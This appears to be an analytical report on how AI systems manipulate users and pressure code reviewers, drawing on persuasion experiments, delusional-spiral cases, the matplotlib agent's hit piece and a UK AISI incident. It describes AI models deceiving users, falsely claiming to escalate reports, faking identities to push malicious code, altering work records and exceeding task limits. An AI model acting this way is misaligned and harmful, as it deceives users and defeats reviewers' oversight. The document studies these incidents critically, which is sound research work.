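Free to choose from its list of tactics, the chatbot most often used pleasure induction, or trying to make people feel good. This tactic appeared in 29.8% of replies about purchases and 45.8% of replies about emotional problems. Urgency appeared in 3.0% and 0.3% of replies respectively, and guilt trips in 2.4% and 5.1%. The experiment therefore tested charm more than pressure, and it cannot show that urgency adds nothing to the effect of a covert aim. It does show that GPT-4o seldom chose urgency, at least in calm conversations about hypothetical problems.

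The tactics made the manipulation easier to notice. Of the people who discussed purchases with the chatbot that had a hidden motive, 13.2% mentioned signs of that motive without being asked. The share rose to 28.9% when the chatbot also had the tactics. Nobody who used the neutral chatbot mentioned such signs. Yet people switched to harmful purchases about equally often with and without the tactics. Either those who noticed did not act on their suspicion, or they did and the tactics worked better on everyone else. The researchers collected these comments afterwards, so some people may have become suspicious only when they looked back.

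Participants could not investigate the products, which had no names or brands, but they could compare the chatbot's advice with the written descriptions. A price above the budget or a lack of reviews was visible throughout the conversation. Many people still moved towards such options, so the chatbot seems to have led them to discount evidence they already had. That is closer to a low d than to a low c. It is also more troubling than persuading people who have no evidence, although choosing an imaginary fitness tracker has no real consequences.

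Most people in every group called the chatbot helpful, so they probably saw little reason to check its advice. Among those who discussed purchases with the version that had a hidden aim and no tactics, 86.8% called it helpful.

### Tactics in everyday advice

The gap between tactics and results also appeared in a larger experiment, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,035 people in the US and the UK talked to GPT-4o about ordinary questions, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or benign, such as promoting the user's wellbeing. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

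The researchers then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations. The tactics these methods detected did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Language models' direct predictions of belief change did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it.

Shen and colleagues compared the tactics with the size of the change, regardless of its direction. Someone who moved 20 points towards the chatbot's aim counted the same as someone who moved 20 points away in irritation. If pressure persuaded some people and provoked reactance in others, this measure would not reveal it as long as both groups moved by a normal amount. The finding still supports Akbulut and colleagues on the narrower point that the number of tactics in a conversation is a poor predictor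 of its influence.

### An index of vulnerability

None of these experiments varied one kind of cue while holding the rest of the message fixed. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, tried to do this with 120 people, each of whom completed twelve tasks with AI responses. Some responses were neutral. Others conveyed similar content with an appeal to authority, emotional urgency, social proof (claims that most people agree) or an appeal to the common good. The researchers also varied the strength of each cue and changed the order of the conditions between participants.

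They scored responses on a "behavioural vulnerability index" from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.58 for authority, 0.53 for emotional urgency, 0.49 for social proof, 0.46 for the common good and 0.22 for the neutral responses. For emotional urgency, the index rose from 0.37 at low strength to 0.69 at high strength.

These figures look like the direct evidence that the DeepMind study lacks, since urgency has its own condition and the index more than doubles. But the index is hard to interpret. Asif and colleagues define it as

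index = α₁ × compliance + α₂ × (1 − trust) + α₃ × emotional reactivity

and they do not give the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃. A message designed to frighten people will usually raise their emotional reactivity, so the index would go up even if nobody complied. The trust term is stranger still. The researchers describe it as the change in a person's trust in AI, so it appears that losing trust raises the index. Someone who took offence at a pushy message, trusted the AI less and refused its suggestion could then score as more vulnerable than someone who calmly accepted it.

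Suppose the three weights are equal, and emotional urgency raises reactivity by 0.5 and lowers trust by 0.43. The index would rise by (0.5 + 0.43)/3 = 0.31, the whole difference between emotional urgency and the neutral responses, even if compliance did not change. These two changes are hypothetical and rather large, but the published figures do not rule them out. The researchers recorded whether each person accepted the AI's suggestion, and the abstract reports a significant change in compliance, but the paper gives no compliance rate for any condition.

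Asif and colleagues also report the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the index inconsistently, giving it as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. A correlation of 0.71 would account for about half of the variation in the index, and one of 0.90 for about four-fifths. One figure might come from individual scores and the other from group averages, which usually correlate more strongly, but the researchers do not explain the difference.

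The stated effect size doesn't match the test result either. The researchers report F(4, 476) = 28.41 and a partial η² of 0.41. Partial η² is the share of variation that the conditions explain after other modelled sources are set aside. The usual formula gives (28.41 × 4)/(28.41 × 4 + 476), or about 0.19, which would still be a sizeable effect but is less than half the reported one.

A separate index measured how far the effects of manipulation persisted after a week. Emotional urgency scored 0.57 and the neutral responses scored 0.32. Because the neutral responses contained no manipulation, part of the index must reflect something else, such as ordinary variation in people's answers.

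The "emotional urgency" condition combines scarcity, fear and time pressure, and earlier research suggests that fear and deadlines can work in different ways. A high score for the combination therefore does not show whether a deadline alone would have any effect.

Response time would have been the most useful measure of scrutiny. Asif and colleagues recorded how long each person took to decide after seeing the AI's response, but they do not report the results. Faster decisions after urgent responses would have been some evidence that people were thinking less before acting, though not conclusive evidence, because people can also reject a pushy message quickly.

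For now, the study provides weak evidence that emotional urgency makes people react and even weaker evidence that it makes them comply. The researchers plan to release anonymised behavioural data. Compliance rates and response times for each condition would resolve much of the uncertainty.

### Factual claims as the main lever

If emotional cues add so little, the facts in AI replies probably explain more of why conversations with AI change people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports large experiments on political opinions. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, how rich in facts the model's replies were mattered more than personalising the messages or using a larger model. Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that AI systems persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant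 facts and evidence.

This helps to explain the DeepMind results. A model with a covert goal and no instructions to manipulate can still make one factual argument after another for its side, and appeals to fear or guilt may add little. They could even make the reply less persuasive by taking up space or making the model seem less trustworthy. The same explanation may apply to Sabour and colleagues' experiment, although a chatbot recommending a product that probably does not exist has little good evidence to rely on.

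A long list of factual claims is hard to check, even though rational persuasion is supposed to survive scrutiny. Suppose, for illustration, that a reply contains 20 claims, one of which is false, and that the reader has time to look up two at random. The reader has a 10% chance of catching the false one. A deadline that left time for only one check would cut that chance to 5%. A calm and well-informed manner could therefore weaken scrutiny without any hostility, and urgency could weaken it further even if it persuaded nobody by itself.

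Political persuasion also differs from scams that use pressure. A voter can think about an argument for weeks and doesn't have to act immediately to change an opinion. A fraudster usually needs the target to take one action, such as making a payment or giving up a password, before the target reconsiders. Facts could matter most in changing opinions, while urgency could matter more in getting someone to act immediately. People in the DeepMind experiments did make immediate choices about money, but the amounts were small and false urgency was not one of the common cues.

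## Emotional escalation over long conversations

Participants in the persuasion experiments mostly had brief conversations with a chatbot about a topic the researchers had chosen. But some people talk to a chatbot for weeks about their own worries and hopes, and these conversations can escalate emotionally over that time even if no message is hostile.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a colleague may be reading their email. The chatbot calls the worry understandable and suggests how the colleague might do it. The user then reports two odd incidents, which the chatbot describes as a pattern. Soon the user's job seems to be at risk. When a friend says it is probably nothing, the user trusts the chatbot more because the friend has not seen all the "evidence". By the end of the evening, a complaint to the boss seems too urgent to leave until morning. Each reply goes slightly further than the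 last, so no single reply gives the user an obvious reason to stop and check.

Hope can grow in the same way. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how Micky Small, a ChatGPT user, went to a beach one evening in April 2025 to meet a date who never came. Stanford's summary of its researchers' work (2026) calls such episodes "delusional spirals", in which a chatbot affirms a user's flawed beliefs and offers comfort and attention without critical feedback. The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion is a belief that does not change when evidence conflicts with it.

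### The case of Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. They talked for about 300 hours over the next three weeks. According to *The New York Times*, whose reporters analysed the transcript, ChatGPT praised a passing remark about physics, helped Brooks turn it into a mathematical theory and told him the theory might be worth a great deal of money. It then claimed to have used the theory to break the encryption that protects payments, and urged him to warn the authorities of a danger to the world.

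Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gives a second account in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), having read the million-word transcript with Brooks's permission. He writes that ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that he had found critical internet vulnerabilities, that the world's fate was in his hands and that signals from his future self showed he could not die.

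Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, according to the *Times*. Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he said he had not finished high school, it listed famous people without formal degrees. He asked whether it was stuck in a role-play, and it denied this. When the security experts and government agencies he wrote to did not reply, ChatGPT told him their silence was a sign of how serious his findings were. Late in the conversation he suggested that the chatbot was hallucinating along with him, and it answered that his doubting was how it knew he was sane.

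In the formula S = e(1 − cd), Brooks had a high c because he checked, and a very low d because his checks failed. If someone checks a false claim *n* times, and each check has the same independent chance *d* of exposing the fault, the probability that every check misses it is (1 − d)ⁿ. Even if *d* were only 10%, the chance that fifty checks would all miss it would be about 0.5%. Brooks's checks were not independent, because he put most of them to the system that had made the claim. ChatGPT also presented his doubts and the experts' silence as support for the theory.

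An outside check finally worked when Brooks described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of it being true close to zero. *Times* reporters then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation and asked them to continue it. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Gemini seems to have helped him earlier because it received the whole story at once, without a history of agreeing with it.

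When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT misled him again by saying it would escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI. He was sceptical and pressed it, and it said it had triggered a review manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it claimed that the conversation was awaiting human review as "a high-severity incident". This was false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation. Adler did find, however, that OpenAI's safety classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

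The false report is a particularly harmful way of lowering d, because by then Brooks had found the fault and was trying to act on it. Someone who believed ChatGPT would have stopped there, but Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. After an exchange with an automated screener, he received a message about how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

### Chat logs from 19 users

One transcript cannot show which parts of this pattern are common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to find out. Dupré (2026) covered it in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, a news report on the website Futurism. The study includes 391,562 messages across 4,761 conversations, but they come from only 19 people.

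The researchers found these people through a survey on harm from chatbots, a support group called the Human Line Project and referrals from journalists. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, now an old model, but the researchers also found sycophancy and delusional content in the chats with GPT-5.

The team read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, which are labels for things a user or chatbot does in a message. One code marks replies that attribute grand significance to the user, and another marks those that dismiss counter-evidence. The team then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted every message, with the three preceding messages as context. On 560 messages that the researchers also labelled, its labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and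 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566, close to the 0.613 that the human raters reached among themselves on a similar measure.

Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. After a message with romantic content from either side, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. This correlation doesn't show that romantic messages prolong conversations, because people who are already attached to a chatbot probably both write such messages and stay longer.

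The chatbots handled crises unreliably. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. In response to 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged violence in either 33.3% or 17% of cases, as the paper gives both figures. The 17% figure may be a slip, since it nearly matches the share in which the chatbots discouraged violence (16.7%).

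The headline figure for sycophancy also needs careful interpretation. Dupré reports that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, while the paper itself gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%". The category includes summarising what the user said to signal understanding, as a good listener would, and such summaries appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show how unusual the figure is.

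The study has a larger gap on the question of scrutiny, because none of its 28 codes records insults, threats against the user or urgency cues. The codes also record whether something is present, not how intense it is. The study shows that validation and talk of grand significance were common in these conversations, but it provides much less evidence that emotional intensity rose over time, or that users checked less as it did. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that extended conversations can amplify delusion-related language, but language is also an indirect sign of whether somebody is still checking.

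### The amplification spiral

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose a mechanism that they call the "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through one. They suggest that three tendencies of chatbots combine:

- Linguistic alignment means that the chatbot picks up the user's words and sentence structure, which probably makes it seem more trustworthy.
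- Hyperpersonalised generation means that it builds new content from the user's own ideas and history. In one case from the media, a user asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food, and it claimed to find references to his mother and to intelligence agencies.
- Sycophancy means that it validates the result and does not test it against reality.

Alignment and personalisation help explain why a spiral feels like discovery. A chatbot that only agreed would soon become dull, but one that keeps finding new evidence gives the user something to be excited or frightened about. A chatbot can also continue indefinitely, whereas a friend would eventually get tired or irritated.

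Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis. Separate studies support each tendency, but nobody has shown that they combine to produce delusions, and no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The hypothesis also does not explain why most heavy users are unaffected.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test the role of sycophancy in delusional spiraling. The simulated user spirals despite updating beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Preventing the chatbot from making false claims did not remove the effect, presumably because a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy did not remove it either, so warnings will not be enough to protect real people if they behave at all like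 the simulated user.

### Simulated users and a longer conversation

Deliberately drawing people into a delusion would be unethical, so researchers often use language models to play the user. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), by Dohnány and colleagues, reports 300 simulated conversations in which paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's, and vice versa.

Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tested whether deliberate manipulation is more effective in longer conversations. Their simulated users, each with a personality description, faced eight decisions, from what to have for lunch to whether to report unethical behaviour at work. The malicious assistants had instructions to steer users towards choices that contradicted the users' own goals. When one user wanted to report misconduct, the assistant praised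 his father's integrity, warned that reporting could leave him in a dead-end job, then reassured him about a softer alternative.

In the short version, the user received one recommendation and could accept it, reject it or ask for more information. The longer version added one round, in which the assistant adjusted its advice to the user's reply. The table shows how often users accepted the malicious advice.

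| Malicious assistant | One recommendation | One extra round |
|---|---|---|
| Planned its strategy beforehand | 14.7% | 35.8% |
| Did not plan | 2.1% | 5.6% |

Acceptance more than doubled in both rows, but most of the simulated users still did not accept the advice at the end. They usually resisted at first, especially when the assistant openly contradicted them, and gave in more often to subtle pressure. Pi and colleagues describe users as increasingly vulnerable as the interaction deepens, but one added round is limited evidence for that. Some of the increase may also come from users who had asked for more information in the short version and would have accepted after getting it.

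Simulated users are weak evidence about people. Developers train language models to be agreeable and follow instructions, so a model playing a user may give in more easily than a person would, or it may resist too consistently because it was told to play a stubborn character. A simulated user also has no savings or career to lose, doesn't go without sleep, and cannot ring a friend halfway through. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that simulation does not capture human emotional responses, which emotional escalation is supposed to work on. Their result is better evidence that a model can adapt its pressure to a reply than that people would yield to that pressure.

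Experiments with real people provide little evidence about the effect of conversation length. De Freitas and colleagues found that the teasing hook worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. Asif and colleagues measured their index again after a week, but the index is too unclear to show whether length matters.

### Illness, steering and selection

The people in these cases may already have been ill, and the chatbot may only have supplied the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway. People have long built delusions around new technology, including radio and television. Fortune (2025) notes that Brooks had no history of mental illness, but a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chats for the *Times* saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought that his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist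 did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

The published clinical evidence is similarly unclear. Augustin and colleagues describe a case report of a patient who relapsed after returning to a chatbot, but who had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication. Stevie Chancellor, one of the researchers on the chat-log study, told Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can set off the spiral but does not create the biological conditions for it. That seems reasonable. Prior vulnerability would explain who spirals, but not whether a more critical chatbot would have prevented the spiral.

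Users also steer the model. One participant in the chat-log study asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into several conversations. If chatbots merely echo such users, the escalation comes from the users.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this with logs from the same 19 people. They treated each message that endorsed a delusion as a push towards further delusional messages. A push starts at strength β and halves every *h* turns, so its strength after *k* turns is β × 0.5^(k/h). Successive pushes add up. The table shows their estimates. The last column gives the average accumulated influence in log-odds, where 1.09 means the odds of a delusional message roughly triple.

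| Direction of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker but lasted longer, and its influence on its own later messages was the largest overall. The statistical model fitted the data significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on users. These results agree with the *Times* test, in which other chatbots placed partway through Brooks's conversation continued in the same manner.

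In the analysis, delusional chatbot messages help to predict later delusional user messages. This counts against the idea that users alone direct the conversation, but it does not prove that chatbots changed anyone's mind. Something outside the chat, such as a sleepless night, could affect both sets of messages. The labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

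Selection bias is the hardest problem to fix. The 19 users came forward because they or their families thought a chatbot had harmed them, and journalists write about the most dramatic cases. Severe distortion of reality occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million Claude conversations in an analysis cited by Augustin and colleagues. Because so many people use chatbots, that could still be a great many conversations. Studies of extreme cases cannot be used to estimate how likely an ordinary long conversation is to escalate, or how often users in such conversations checked what the chatbot said and walked away.

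### Warmth compared with hostility

Hostile output gives people a reason to leave and to distrust what they have just read, but warm output doesn't. Warmth keeps e high, and the Brooks case suggests that it can defeat scrutiny even when c also stays high. An insulted user who asks "Are you sure?" and receives another insult knows that something is wrong, whereas a user who receives a kind and detailed reassurance may feel that the check has succeeded.

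A chatbot can also be warm towards the user while raising alarm about other people. ChatGPT told Brooks that at least one national security agency was probably watching him, and it remained his friendly partner throughout. Like anger at a third party, this kind of alarm gives the user little reason to resist the chatbot. Jared Moore, who led the chat-log study, was struck by the urgency of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks when he read them for the *Times*. Urgent messages from a stranger often look like a scam, but these came from a system that Brooks had named and had trusted for years.

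No experiment has compared a warm chatbot with a hostile one over the same long conversation while measuring whether people check what it says. The cases suggest that warmth is the greater risk when people can leave freely, because hostility would drive many of them away before the stakes could grow. They also suggest that someone or something outside the conversation should do the checking. Opening a new chat with the same system may not be enough, because ChatGPT's memory feature can carry over material from earlier chats.

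## Pressure on people who review AI work

Many organisations already have someone outside the conversation check what an AI system produces. Editors read AI-drafted articles, and managers authorise payments that AI agents have prepared. Agents are models that use software tools to work through many steps by themselves. The best-documented attempts to pressure reviewers come from open-source software, where anyone can propose a change to a project's code and a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides whether to accept it.

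### The reviewer's position

Reviewers have a duty to check AI work, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about film times can choose whether to check the answer. In the formula S = e(1 − cd), c therefore starts high for reviewers, and pressure has more room to lower it. As with urgent messages, most of the danger probably comes from skipped checks, so a project could become much less safe if a usually careful maintainer began to skip them.

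Reviewers also have limited time. Matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language, has about 130 million downloads a month. In a post excerpted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), one of its maintainers wrote that a surge of low-quality changes from AI coding tools was straining the volunteers' ability to keep up.

Reviewers' power to refuse changes protects the project, because unapproved changes have no effect. It also makes the reviewer the main obstacle for an agent trying to get its code accepted. Maintainers usually refuse in public, under their own names. A user can escape a companion app's insults by closing the app, but a web page that accuses a maintainer of misconduct stays up for others to read. Concern for reputation can also make reviewers more careful, since a maintainer who lets in malicious code will have to explain it to the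 project's users.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster, as Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent used the account crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing website GitHub and also went by MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model tools and broad permission to act. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recognised the change as AI work and closed it. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, and matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

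The agent responded on GitHub with a link to a blog post it had published that named Shambaugh and accused him of gatekeeping. It added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Shambaugh answered with his own blog post, calling the attack an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". The agent then posted an apology but kept submitting changes to other projects. The attack did not get the code into matplotlib.

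*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. "Coerce" doesn't quite fit, because a coercive threat lets the target avoid harm by complying, whereas this agent did the harm first and did not offer to undo it. The attack might have more influence on the next maintainer who considers refusing the agent than on Shambaugh, but nobody has studied whether other maintainers became more lenient.

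The agent's complaint had some merit, because Shambaugh had applied a rule about who may contribute, and matplotlib may have lost a useful improvement as a result. But the rule saves reviewers' time, and the task was labelled for newcomers, who would learn little if agents did all the easy work. In the formula, the rule put e close to zero for any change that came openly from an agent. The attack therefore had to change Shambaugh's mind about the rule before it could affect how carefully he read the code. If he had given in and the code had turned out to be fine, matplotlib would have suffered process harm without outcome harm.

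#### Who decided on the attack

It is still uncertain how much of this the agent did by itself. Shambaugh plotted its GitHub activity in the third part of his account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack 8 hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The pattern makes it unlikely that a person was typing every message, but it would have looked the same if a person had given a single instruction in the eighth hour.

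The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects without human help. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched it between several AI models. The article also reports that the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh. This account is weak evidence because the operator is anonymous and has good reason to avoid blame, but it is consistent with the activity log.

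OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md that describes their character. According to an excerpt on Slashdot, Shambaugh thought this agent's file was probably "primed for drama" and that the agent researched, wrote and published the attack in keeping with it. He put the chance that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. If he is right, the operator's personality instructions made an attack more likely without naming a target.

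Readers disagreed about whether the agent had acted on its own. The security expert Bruce Schneier linked to the case in *Malicious AI* (2026), where one commenter objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Another suspected that a malicious person was behind it, and a third replied that people who had used OpenClaw thought it was technically possible. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself but noted that its owner could easily have told it to. The AI Incident Database uses the word "allegedly" in its entry. A commenter on The Shamblog reported that some readers had retaliated by filling the agent's pages with text intended to disrupt any AI model that read them.

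Ars Technica published quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, then apologised and withdrew the article. Its reporter had not checked the quotations, even though no hostile AI output had discouraged checking.

### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had targeted real people. The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet. These were 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

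In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test, then created false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes how the agent timed these identities' endorsements to look independent. When a GitHub user publicly identified the malicious code, the agent altered the record of its work and claimed to have included the code by accident. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that it also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

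Most of this pressure was false agreement, and the remark about fairness was mild compared with the attack on Shambaugh. The endorsements made it seem that other people had already looked at the code, which gave the maintainer a reason to skip a check (lowering c). After someone had found the fault, the claim of an accident gave the maintainer a reason not to act on the fault (lowering d).

The false identities may also have made the pressure more effective, since people in the negotiation experiments conceded to anger mainly when they thought it came from a person. Shambaugh wrote that knowing an AI agent had written the attack on him spared him the fear of an obsessive human who might hurt him. The maintainer in the AISI incident appeared to be dealing with several people.

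#### The test conditions

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within its limits. That does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also exceeded those limits in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to use social engineering.

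Experts drew different lessons from this. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She added that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, took the incident more seriously because similar behaviour had appeared in models from several developers. Schneier concluded from the published prompt, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models had found loopholes in their rules rather than broken them.

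AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing and warned that it could not say how likely the behaviour would be under other conditions. But the matplotlib agent had already pressured a reviewer during ordinary use five months earlier, without using malicious code or pretending to be human.

#### The October follow-ups

In October, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a closer study of the worst run. They replayed the run in a simulation without internet access. During a long task, an agent's earlier work is condensed into a summary that the agent then relies on. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked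 it about the attack.

With about four added statements, the model answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was outside the task's limits. With 16 statements, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A reviewer who asks an agent whether its work is safe may therefore get an honest answer that is a poor guide to what the agent is doing.

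Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and the errors always favoured continuing the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named the same problem in August, along with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside AISI's study. Anthropic's assessment called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports.

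The AISI researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main explanation it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
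| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A model's reasons for stopping matter because a reviewer who refuses can also block the model in practice. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it might have if the attack had been easier. The same could be true of any model that stops only because it cannot get past the reviewer.

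The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they act as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

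These experiments measured propensity but not efficacy, because no real maintainer took part.

### The XZ Utils precedent

People have successfully used similar pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools found in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained the tools for years, largely alone and without pay. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained on the project's public mailing list that Collin was too slow. One, using the name Jigar Kumar, wrote that Collin had lost interest or no longer cared, and that nothing would improve without a new maintainer.

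Collin replied that he had not lost interest but had long-term mental health problems, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Another account expressed sympathy, then told him the community wanted more. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a hidden way into computers that used them. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it in late March while investigating why remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then the versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux.

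Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many people who have studied the emails suspect that the complaints came from whoever was behind Jia Tan, partly because the accounts that sent them had almost no other history, but this remains unproven. It is also unclear how much the complaints contributed, because Collin was already overworked and Jia Tan had earned trust with months of good work.

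Unlike the attack on Shambaugh, the complaints offered an easy way out. Like a frightening message that offers a simple remedy, they described a problem that Collin could solve by accepting help from someone who was already there. They also didn't include a request to approve any particular change. Once Jia Tan could publish new versions, the person who wrote the malicious code was also one of the people responsible for checking it, so c fell close to zero without anyone having to deceive Collin about the code itself.

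This took more than two years, whereas the matplotlib agent published its attack within hours. An AI agent could in principle spend just as long, and it would need much less effort than a person to maintain several believable identities for two years.

### What two failures can show

Both AI attempts failed, but that is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. If half of them succeeded, two would still both fail a quarter of the time. Successful attempts are also less likely to become public. The XZ attack came to light only because Freund looked into a small delay.

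The AISI evidence is less affected by this problem because the institute reviewed all 122 runs, not just those that had drawn complaints. Its first alert came from its own network monitoring. The Record reports that AISI has since begun scanning about 40,000 earlier test runs for similar behaviour.

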